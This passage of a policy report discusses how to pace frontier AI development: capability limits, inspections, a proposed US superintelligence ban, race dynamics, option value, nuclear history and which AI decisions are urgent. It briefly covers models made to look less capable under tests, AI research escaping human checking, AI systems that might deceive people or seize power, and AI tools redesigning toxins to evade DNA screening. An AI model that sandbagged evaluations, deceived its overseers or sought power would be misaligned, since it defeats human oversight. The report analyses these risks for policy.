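On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as assistants, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. If the limit applied only to loss,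 a company could stop pretraining just short of it, spend the rest of its computing power on reinforcement learning, and end up with a much more capable model without breaking the rules.

A capability limit gives developers a reason to make a model look worse than it is. On ordinary benchmarks they have the opposite incentive, and examiners know how to guard against memorised answers. Inspectors would have to test the raw model, before reinforcement learning, on text that the company hadn't chosen. Because perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens, they would also need to convert the scores to a common unit, such as loss per character. These tests would still cover only the model that the company showed them.

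Inspectors could track computing power to find out whether a company has a better model elsewhere. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate computing power, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee their AI agents. If a company's declared training runs used far less computing power than its chips could provide, the company would have to explain the difference.

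Someone would also have to verify whether the safeguards are good enough, and there is no agreed test for that. Two companies could report the same perplexity and disagree about whether people could still monitor their models.

Checks also conflict with trade secrets. Anthropic redacted METR's October assessment to keep confidential information from helping other developers, but METR could still publish its broadest conclusions. Inspectors might similarly report that a company was within a capability limit without revealing how they knew. Rivals would then have to trust the inspectors. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank supervisor can call on a state with the power to punish the bank.

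A signatory could defect by hiding a model, and a company that never signed could carry on. Governments might encourage both. Altman and Brockman themselves write that countries have "a growing stake" in having the most capable systems, so a government that thought its security was at risk might ask its companies to exceed the limit in secret.

### A ban in law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to require this refusal by law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. Companies that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison. In the terms of the model, the bill relies on punishment, while OpenAI's proposal relies on goodwill.

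The agency would have to decide whether a system matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or "can easily be modified" to do so. Inspectors can test what a model does today, but it is much harder to show that nobody could easily modify it to do more next month. The definition may also already cover too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has traits that the bill would ban, by the sponsors' own account. The bill's definition also starts at human level, well below what most people mean by superintelligence.

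A federal law would bind every company in America equally, so none would lose business to an American rival by obeying it. The likely defectors are abroad. The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere, but the American ban would take effect even if those efforts had not succeeded. This is one reason the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps even for years, but rejects a permanent ban by one country.

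Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faces long odds in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree even on milder rules, though several employees of leading AI companies support it.

### Why the race may be weaker than it looks

Very few organisations can train a frontier model, and six of them signed the September accord. All organisations that train these models depend on a short supply chain. A handful of companies design the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest features. Governments could use this chain to find out who is able to break an agreement. The Chip Security Act would require exported advanced chips to have some means of confirming their location. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz,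 2026) supports this bill and two others as ways to restrain China.

Several of the competitors also say they would rather go slower. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. If they mean it, their interests mostly align, and each needs assurance that the others will slow down too. In the model, *B* would then be large compared with *G*, and fairly modest inspections might be enough.

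In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it.

The advantage of being first may also be smaller than people assume. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances also decide wars. This should persuade anyone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow. If armed forces need years to reorganise around a new capability, a country that gets it six months late may lose very little.

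Competition for staff can even encourage caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that the companies they turned down became much more interested in that practice after hearing why. Mowshowitz likes this effect but thinks the harm from Anthropic's approach outweighs it, because the company's attempt to lead on safety also involves racing to superintelligence, which makes others race.

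### Why the race may be as strong as it looks

People who want to slow AI development don't believe they can stop it. Amodei's November essay calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Even Bauschard accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) objects even to a slowdown, which is much less than a pause. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and if they are only about three months behind, as Epoch AI estimated, a one-year American slowdown could use up the lead several times over.

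Company leaders' statements about slowing down are also weak evidence. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. A slowdown that kept all companies in their current positions would benefit the leader most. Companies further behind would have more reason to refuse, or to sign an agreement and then cheat.

Public opinion has so far led to a voluntary accord and a bill that few expect to pass. Voters who tell pollsters that AI is dangerous may not vote on that basis, while the companies care about the outcome every day.

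The conditions for Dafoe's mechanism also hold more fully for AI research inside companies than for almost any other use of AI. The leading companies are close competitors, and the possible advantage is enormous if AI can speed up its own development. A company can use an unreleased model on its own computers without anyone outside noticing, so inspectors' access to the companies matters a great deal.

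However, rivalry between American companies needs a different remedy from rivalry between the United States and China. Congress could end most of the pressure that American companies put on each other with a single law, as legislatures have done with many dangerous products, but no legislature can bind both the United States and China. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. It helps after an accident, but it doesn't let either side check what the other is training.

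Any agreement that relies on chips being scarce will also get harder to enforce. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 550. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips from its power supply alone, but 550 would fit in an ordinary office building.

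## Which decisions are forced and which can wait

Inspectors can find 100,000 chips much more easily than 550, so governments that want to limit AI training by tracking chips need an agreement while training still takes a lot of them. Many other decisions about AI don't get harder with time, and some get easier as people learn more. To tell which are which, a government can ask four questions about each decision:

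1. Can another actor settle the matter first?
2. Does waiting remove options?
3. How much lead time does a response need?
4. Can society withhold use of the technology until it has decided, at a cost it can bear?

### From four questions to a deadline

The first three questions together give a date. Take the health ministry that wanted to keep patients' scans in public hands. Suppose the hospitals will sign their twenty-year contracts in 18 months, and the ministry needs 12 months to write a rule and bring it into force. It then has 6 months to make up its mind. More generally, if *A* is the date when another actor will settle the matter, *R* the date when important options disappear, and *ℓ* the lead time, the last safe date for a decision is

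$$\min(A, R) - \ell$$

If neither *A* nor *R* is expected, even an important decision has no deadline. If the formula gives a date in the past, the response is already late, as Mosca's inequality shows for some encrypted data.

The fourth question is whether a government can move the deadline. If the ministry can quickly order hospitals to sign nothing for two years, it gains that time to think, and the hospitals lose whatever the supplier would have paid them during the delay. The disadvantages of withholding may also grow as rivals adopt the technology, through the mechanism Dafoe describes.

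Which decisions are forced and which can wait depends partly on what a society controls. Portugal can decide whether its judges may use AI in sentencing, but not whether American companies let AI run their research. On the second issue, it is more useful for Portugal to ask how to prepare for whatever those companies do.

### Leaving problems to later AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a narrower version of this test, asking which problems people could leave to a superintelligence that does what they want. Finding new drugs is one, because AI would soon do so much more of it that earlier human work would hardly count. But they describe several conditions under which leaving a problem to later AI would fail.

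One reason some decisions can't wait for superintelligence to help is that the problem can arrive first. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to stage a coup. The group would then control any superintelligence built in that country, so nobody else could use it to restore the old balance of power.

In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes well before the problem does. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. Some responses also take years, such as negotiating a treaty or training an official, and superintelligence might not shorten this much. Presidents and chief executives usually hold office for years, so people choosing leaders today may be choosing who will be in charge when superintelligence arrives.

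Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first, because a country that has already done so has no reason to sign. For example, the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains if it gets there first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of having everything.

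This last condition is less convincing than the others. The winner would have to keep its promise when nobody could force it to, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such a promise credible is very hard. They hope AI could help, but that help might come too late. A government that already expects to win also has less reason to make the deal, so the chance to make it may already be shrinking.

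MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreements that buy time. Governments could agree that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, or without wide international approval, and use the delay to work out better rules. The answer to the fourth question is clearly yes here, because nobody can send such a probe today, so nobody gives up anything by waiting.

### What waiting is worth

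Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea to environmental economics in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. The forest may contain valuable genetic information, but nobody knows yet. The government can keep the forest now and still clear it later, but it can't undo the clearing. A comparison of average benefits that ignores this difference makes clearing look better than it is.

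A numerical example shows how much waiting can be worth. Suppose a government can take an irreversible step that is equally likely to bring a gain of 100 or a loss of 80. Acting now is worth 10 on average, so a government that had to choose between now and never should act. But if it will learn next year which result to expect, it can wait and act only if the news is good, gaining 100 half the time and nothing otherwise. That averages 50, or 45 if a gain next year is worth nine-tenths as much as the same gain today, so waiting is better by 35. At the same yearly discount, waiting would still be slightly better if the news took fifteen years to arrive.

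A rival can reverse this result. Let *q* be the chance that a rival acts during the wait, takes away the government's choice and leaves it with a loss of 80. Waiting is then worth

$$45(1-q) - 80q = 45 - 125q$$

This falls below 10 once *q*, the chance that someone else will act, exceeds 0.28. Hurrying is then the better choice, even though the government knows no more than before.

But this is true only if acting first stops the rival. If the rival would do the same damage anyway, and the government could still take its own step afterwards, the threat lowers the value of acting and waiting equally, and waiting stays ahead by 35. People who want to win a race to superintelligence often overlook this. A country that builds a dangerous system first would still have to use its lead to prevent a second country from building another.

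The OECD chapter adds that delay helps only if people can learn something from it, and that waiting can itself do irreversible damage, as when greenhouse gases build up. It also cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than accurate ordinary estimates, such as estimates of the forest's value to people in other countries. So option value may not be large enough to settle a decision by itself.

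### Learning while a technology spreads

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. In their main example, the new technology improves faster than the old one but has a 20% chance of being seriously harmful. If it is, the harm appears after 20 years on average, and each sector using the technology then has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back to the old one. Each year without harm makes it less likely that the technology is harmful, and after 20 such years the chance has fallen from 20% to about 8%.

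The best policy in this model is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the new technology first and add the others as confidence grows. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6%, and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8%.

Fast progress can be a reason to decide slowly about adopting a technology, even though it makes the technology better. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the harm grows with the technology's power, so a technology that improves faster can also cause worse disasters. Faster improvement also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so people lose relatively little by starting a few years later.

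The model supports this conclusion only if the new technology grows more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% a year in the example. A century of progress in a decade would break that condition. The model also has one planner and no rival country, so it is a better guide to decisions about AI in schools than about AI in missiles. Acemoglu and Lensman, who use schools as one of their examples, think it may be impossible to take chatbots out of secondary education even if it becomes clear that pupils are learning less.

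Another assumption is that society learns about the harm at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2025) changes this assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If people can discover the harms of AI only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption brings both the benefits and knowledge of the harms sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* describes this as a reversal of the precautionary argument.

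Both results can hold, for different harms. Cryptographers can look for weaknesses in a cipher before anyone uses it, but nobody can find out in a laboratory what five years of talking to a chatbot does to a lonely teenager. Faster adoption is a risky way to learn about harms that users can't undo.

A limited test is one way to get information without taking the whole risk. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between releasing a system at once and testing it in a sandbox, meaning controlled use by a limited group. After the test, the regulator either releases the system or withdraws it. This splits one irreversible decision into two smaller ones, as long as the harm appears during the test and stays within the test group.

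### How long nuclear decisions took

The history of nuclear weapons offers a way to check the test, because governments made some decisions about them within a year and others only after about two decades. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 1 August 1946, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which moved control of the programme from the army to a civilian commission. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned its members from testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space, came in 1963. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

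Congress had good reason to hurry over domestic control. The army was running a huge wartime organisation, and the longer it stayed in charge, the harder it might have been to remove. But the quick decision included a mistake. The Act cut Britain off from research it had contributed to, and Britain built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Congress was able to correct this part of its decision, and the two countries restored full cooperation in 1958, but by then Britain had spent years duplicating American work.

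The delay over testing did a different kind of damage, because the nuclear powers exploded hundreds of bombs in the open air before the treaty and nobody could remove the fallout people had already absorbed. But governments could still agree to stop, so by this report's definitions the decision was urgent rather than forced. The delay also allowed time for methods of detecting tests from a distance to improve, so governments could agree to ban the tests they could detect without inspectors on each other's territory and leave out underground tests.

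The delay in controlling proliferation did remove options. One country had nuclear weapons in 1945, but by 1968 five had tested them, and negotiators had to accept all five as nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An agreement before the first Soviet test in August 1949 might have prevented this. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but it would not give up its bombs until inspections were in place, and the Soviet Union would not accept inspections while the Americans kept their bombs. So governments probably could not have reached an agreement before the Soviet test, even though that was when one would have been most valuable.

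Late decisions still helped. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Many countries had their own reasons for giving up the idea, but the treaty probably made it easier for them to trust that their neighbours had done the same.

All of these delays did harm, but only the delay over proliferation permanently closed off options. It is easy to take the delays too lightly because the world got through the 1950s and 1960s without a nuclear war. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in one, historians would judge the missing agreements much more harshly.

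The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. If weapons research had gone ten times faster while Congress and diplomats kept their usual pace, the monopoly would have lasted about five months, and Congress would still have been debating who should run the laboratories when a second country got the bomb.

### Verdicts on eight decisions

The table applies the four questions to eight decisions that AI raises. For several of them, only part of the decision is forced.

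| Decision | Verdict | Weakest point of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Letting AI run AI research | Forced now in countries with leading AI companies, at least on who may inspect and halt it | Nobody knows how soon AI will be able to run the research well |
| Replacing cryptography | Forced, and already late for secrets that must last | The public can't tell how practical the new attacks are |
| Screening DNA orders | Forced now, and cheap | One supplier that doesn't screen can undo much of the benefit |
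| Autonomous weapons | Forced within a few years | The countries whose agreement matters most don't want binding rules |
| Rules for high-risk AI | Most can wait a few years | Systems sold during the delay may escape the rules |
| Labour and tax policy | Most can wait | The owners of AI may become too powerful to tax |
| Legal status of AI systems | Rights can wait, but research on them can't | If AI systems can suffer, delay may do enormous harm |
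| Claims on space resources | A holding agreement is worth making soon, and detailed rules can wait | A country strong enough to dominate space might ignore it |

### Decisions that are due now

A company can hand its AI research over to AI without telling anyone, so the decision can be made before a legislature notices. Waiting may also remove options. If AI systems come to do work that people can't follow, the company may no longer be able to check whether its next model is safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that machine-learning researchers have influence now because companies need them. These researchers could refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, but that threat will have little effect once AI can do their jobs.

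Governments can wait to decide whether to ban or allow automated research, but they need to settle early who may see how much of the research AI is doing, and what would trigger a review. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as AI doing half the labour of machine-learning research, because gradual change may never provide an obvious moment to act.

That trigger would be hard to apply. AI already writes most of the code at leading companies but is poor at choosing which ideas to pursue, so inspectors would get different answers depending on whether they count hours, tasks or results. The deadline could also be years away if Kirgis and colleagues' agents are typical. Still, setting a trigger too early does little harm, while setting it too late could leave inspectors with nothing they can understand.

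The case for replacing cryptography is more straightforward, because spies may already be storing messages to read later and a replacement exists.

DNA screening gets less attention than either. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus or toxin, but much of this screening is voluntary. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 an executive order called for officials to revise or replace those rules. Screening delays very few honest customers, while a single attacker could act before governments do and release a pathogen that nobody could take back.

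How long governments can wait to require DNA screening depends partly on the number of suppliers. Governments can screen orders fairly easily while most laboratories buy long pieces of DNA from specialist companies. If laboratories start making them on their own machines, governments will have to get screening built into thousands of devices, including those already sold.

An attacker could get around screening by using a supplier that doesn't check orders, or by splitting an order between several that do. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Suppliers updated their software, which then caught most of the redesigned toxins but not all. These gaps are a reason to keep improving screening rather than wait for a perfect version.

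### Autonomous weapons and the limits of consensus

Governments have been meeting at the United Nations in Geneva for 13 years to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to making it binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin by the end of 2026.

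*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks take place under a 128-member weapons convention that decides by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Organisers had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Diplomats spent the last night arguing over a few words.

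This decision looks forced when judged by the four questions. Armies can settle the matter by buying the weapons and training with them, while a treaty would take years even if negotiations went well. There is still some time to act. Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike targets independently are already deployed in a few conflict zones, but not yet widely. The fourth question is the difficult one, because a country at war may think holding back is too dangerous, and the countries with the most advanced weapons have the most to lose from a ban.

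A decision can therefore be forced even when nobody is able to make it. Some observers want willing countries to write a treaty outside the convention. Canada began such an effort on landmines in October 1996, after talks under the same convention had produced only weak limits, and 122 countries signed a complete ban 14 months later. Although the United States, Russia and China stayed out, the ban reduced the use and sale of mines for many years. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

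The landmine treaty suggests that countries can act quickly if they don't wait for the most reluctant ones, but that members may leave if a threatening neighbour never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons could be harder to sustain, because these weapons are likely to become much more useful as AI improves.

### Rules and policies that can wait

The European Union has chosen to delay one of the largest parts of its AI Act, the duties on "high-risk" AI such as systems that sort job applications, assess borrowers or help the police. An amendment moved the start date for these stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. AI built into products with separate safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, has until 2 August 2028, the law firm Garrigues reports.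 European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) therefore gives 2028 as the year when the whole Act takes effect.

This delay passes most of the test. If a bank in Milan uses a bad credit-scoring system, legislators can still regulate it two years later. Other countries' choices don't take that option away, and laws on discrimination and data protection apply in the meantime. The delay will harm people who are wrongly refused a loan before then, so the rules are urgent for them even though nothing forces legislators to act by a particular date.

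But waiting has option value only if somebody uses the time to learn. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and complains that the amendment delayed the requirements without fixing them. People who think the Act requires too little could make a similar complaint. The postponed duties include keeping logs and reporting serious incidents, which would have helped legislators learn what the rules should be. It would have been better to start those duties on time and postpone the more expensive ones.

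Delay may also remove some options. The original Act mostly exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, unless their makers later changed the design significantly. If the cutoff for that exemption moves with the deadline, companies can put more exempt systems on the market during every month of delay.

Labour and tax policy is easier to postpone. Legislatures change taxes every year, and no other country can decide how Canada supports people who lose their jobs. A government that acts on early forecasts may also help the wrong workers, as a government that believed Hinton's forecast about radiologists would have done.

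Income support takes time to prepare mostly because of the administration involved. In March 2020 the US Congress voted for emergency payments to most households, and the money began to arrive within about three weeks because the tax authority already had many people's bank details. But many state unemployment offices had to pay extra benefits through decades-old computer systems, and some people waited months. A government can decide how much support to give later, but it needs a working payment system before a large number of people lose their jobs.

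The main danger is that AI makes a few owners so rich that no legislature can tax them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about agreeing before anyone knows who will win also applies to taxes. A legislature could pass a tax now that starts only if one company's profits exceed, for example, 5% of national income. No company is close to that today, so nobody would owe the tax yet, and it might meet less resistance now than later.

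### Legal status and space

Nobody knows whether AI systems can have experiences, and mistakes in either direction could be serious. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss giving AI systems the rights to hold property, make contracts, earn wages and sue for damages. These rights might give an AI system a peaceful way to pursue its goals, and so less reason to deceive people or seize power. They might also make a takeover easier, because the system would already have money and legal standing.

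Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. Later legislatures could repeal these laws more easily than they could withdraw rights already granted. This favours waiting to grant rights, because we might learn more from research about which systems, if any, can suffer.

Society could in principle avoid the fourth question by not building AI systems that can suffer. But without a reliable test, developers can't tell which systems those are, and companies already run huge numbers of copies of their models. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want work on the question to begin now, along with minimum standards, such as requiring that any sentient AI be able to refuse a task for good reasons.

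Countries have longer to decide who can claim resources in space, but a chance to decide may come well before the deadline. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming the Moon or an asteroid as territory, but leaves unclear who owns material that a company digs out. A 2015 US law lets American companies keep what they extract. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The 1967 treaty, the last significant agreement, had gone almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so the next one could still apply when large-scale industry in space becomes possible.

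They suggest rules that take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Countries could sign such a rule while they have little at stake and revise it before it takes effect. A country about to dominate the solar system might ignore the rule, but a clear rule would give other countries a shared reason to object early.

Writing detailed property rights for asteroids now would be a mistake, because nobody knows what will be valuable there or who will be able to reach it. The Outer Space Treaty's drafters could not have foreseen in 1967 that private companies would launch most of the world's satellites.

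### Preparing to decide later

Governments that postpone a rule can still prepare to make one later. Bullock (2026) and Christoph Winter, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose what they call "radical optionality", in which governments would avoid restrictive rules for now but build the ability to regulate very advanced AI if it arrives. Governments would require companies to report important information, protect whistleblowers, and make it easier to hire technical experts. Bullock cites Britain's AI Security Institute, which gets ten times as much funding as its American counterpart.

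The proposal in the Institute for Law & AI's *Radical Optionality* depends on the assumption that building the necessary institutions will take years, so governments that start only once transformative AI exists will be too late. Even if a legislature can pass a law in a week, hiring and training a few hundred inspectors takes longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect much slower change, but their case for resilience leads to similar measures. They compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial society but futile to try to predict computers.

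Bullock acknowledges that libertarians may expect a government given this power to imagine problems that justify using it. The opposite failure seems just as likely. An agency could collect excellent information for years and never use its powers, because each month's evidence looked only slightly worse than the last month's. Meanwhile, companies and customers may come to depend on whatever the agency has left alone, which could settle the question by default. A legislature can reduce this risk by attaching a date or a measurable trigger to each postponement, after which the agency must either act or explain publicly why it has not.
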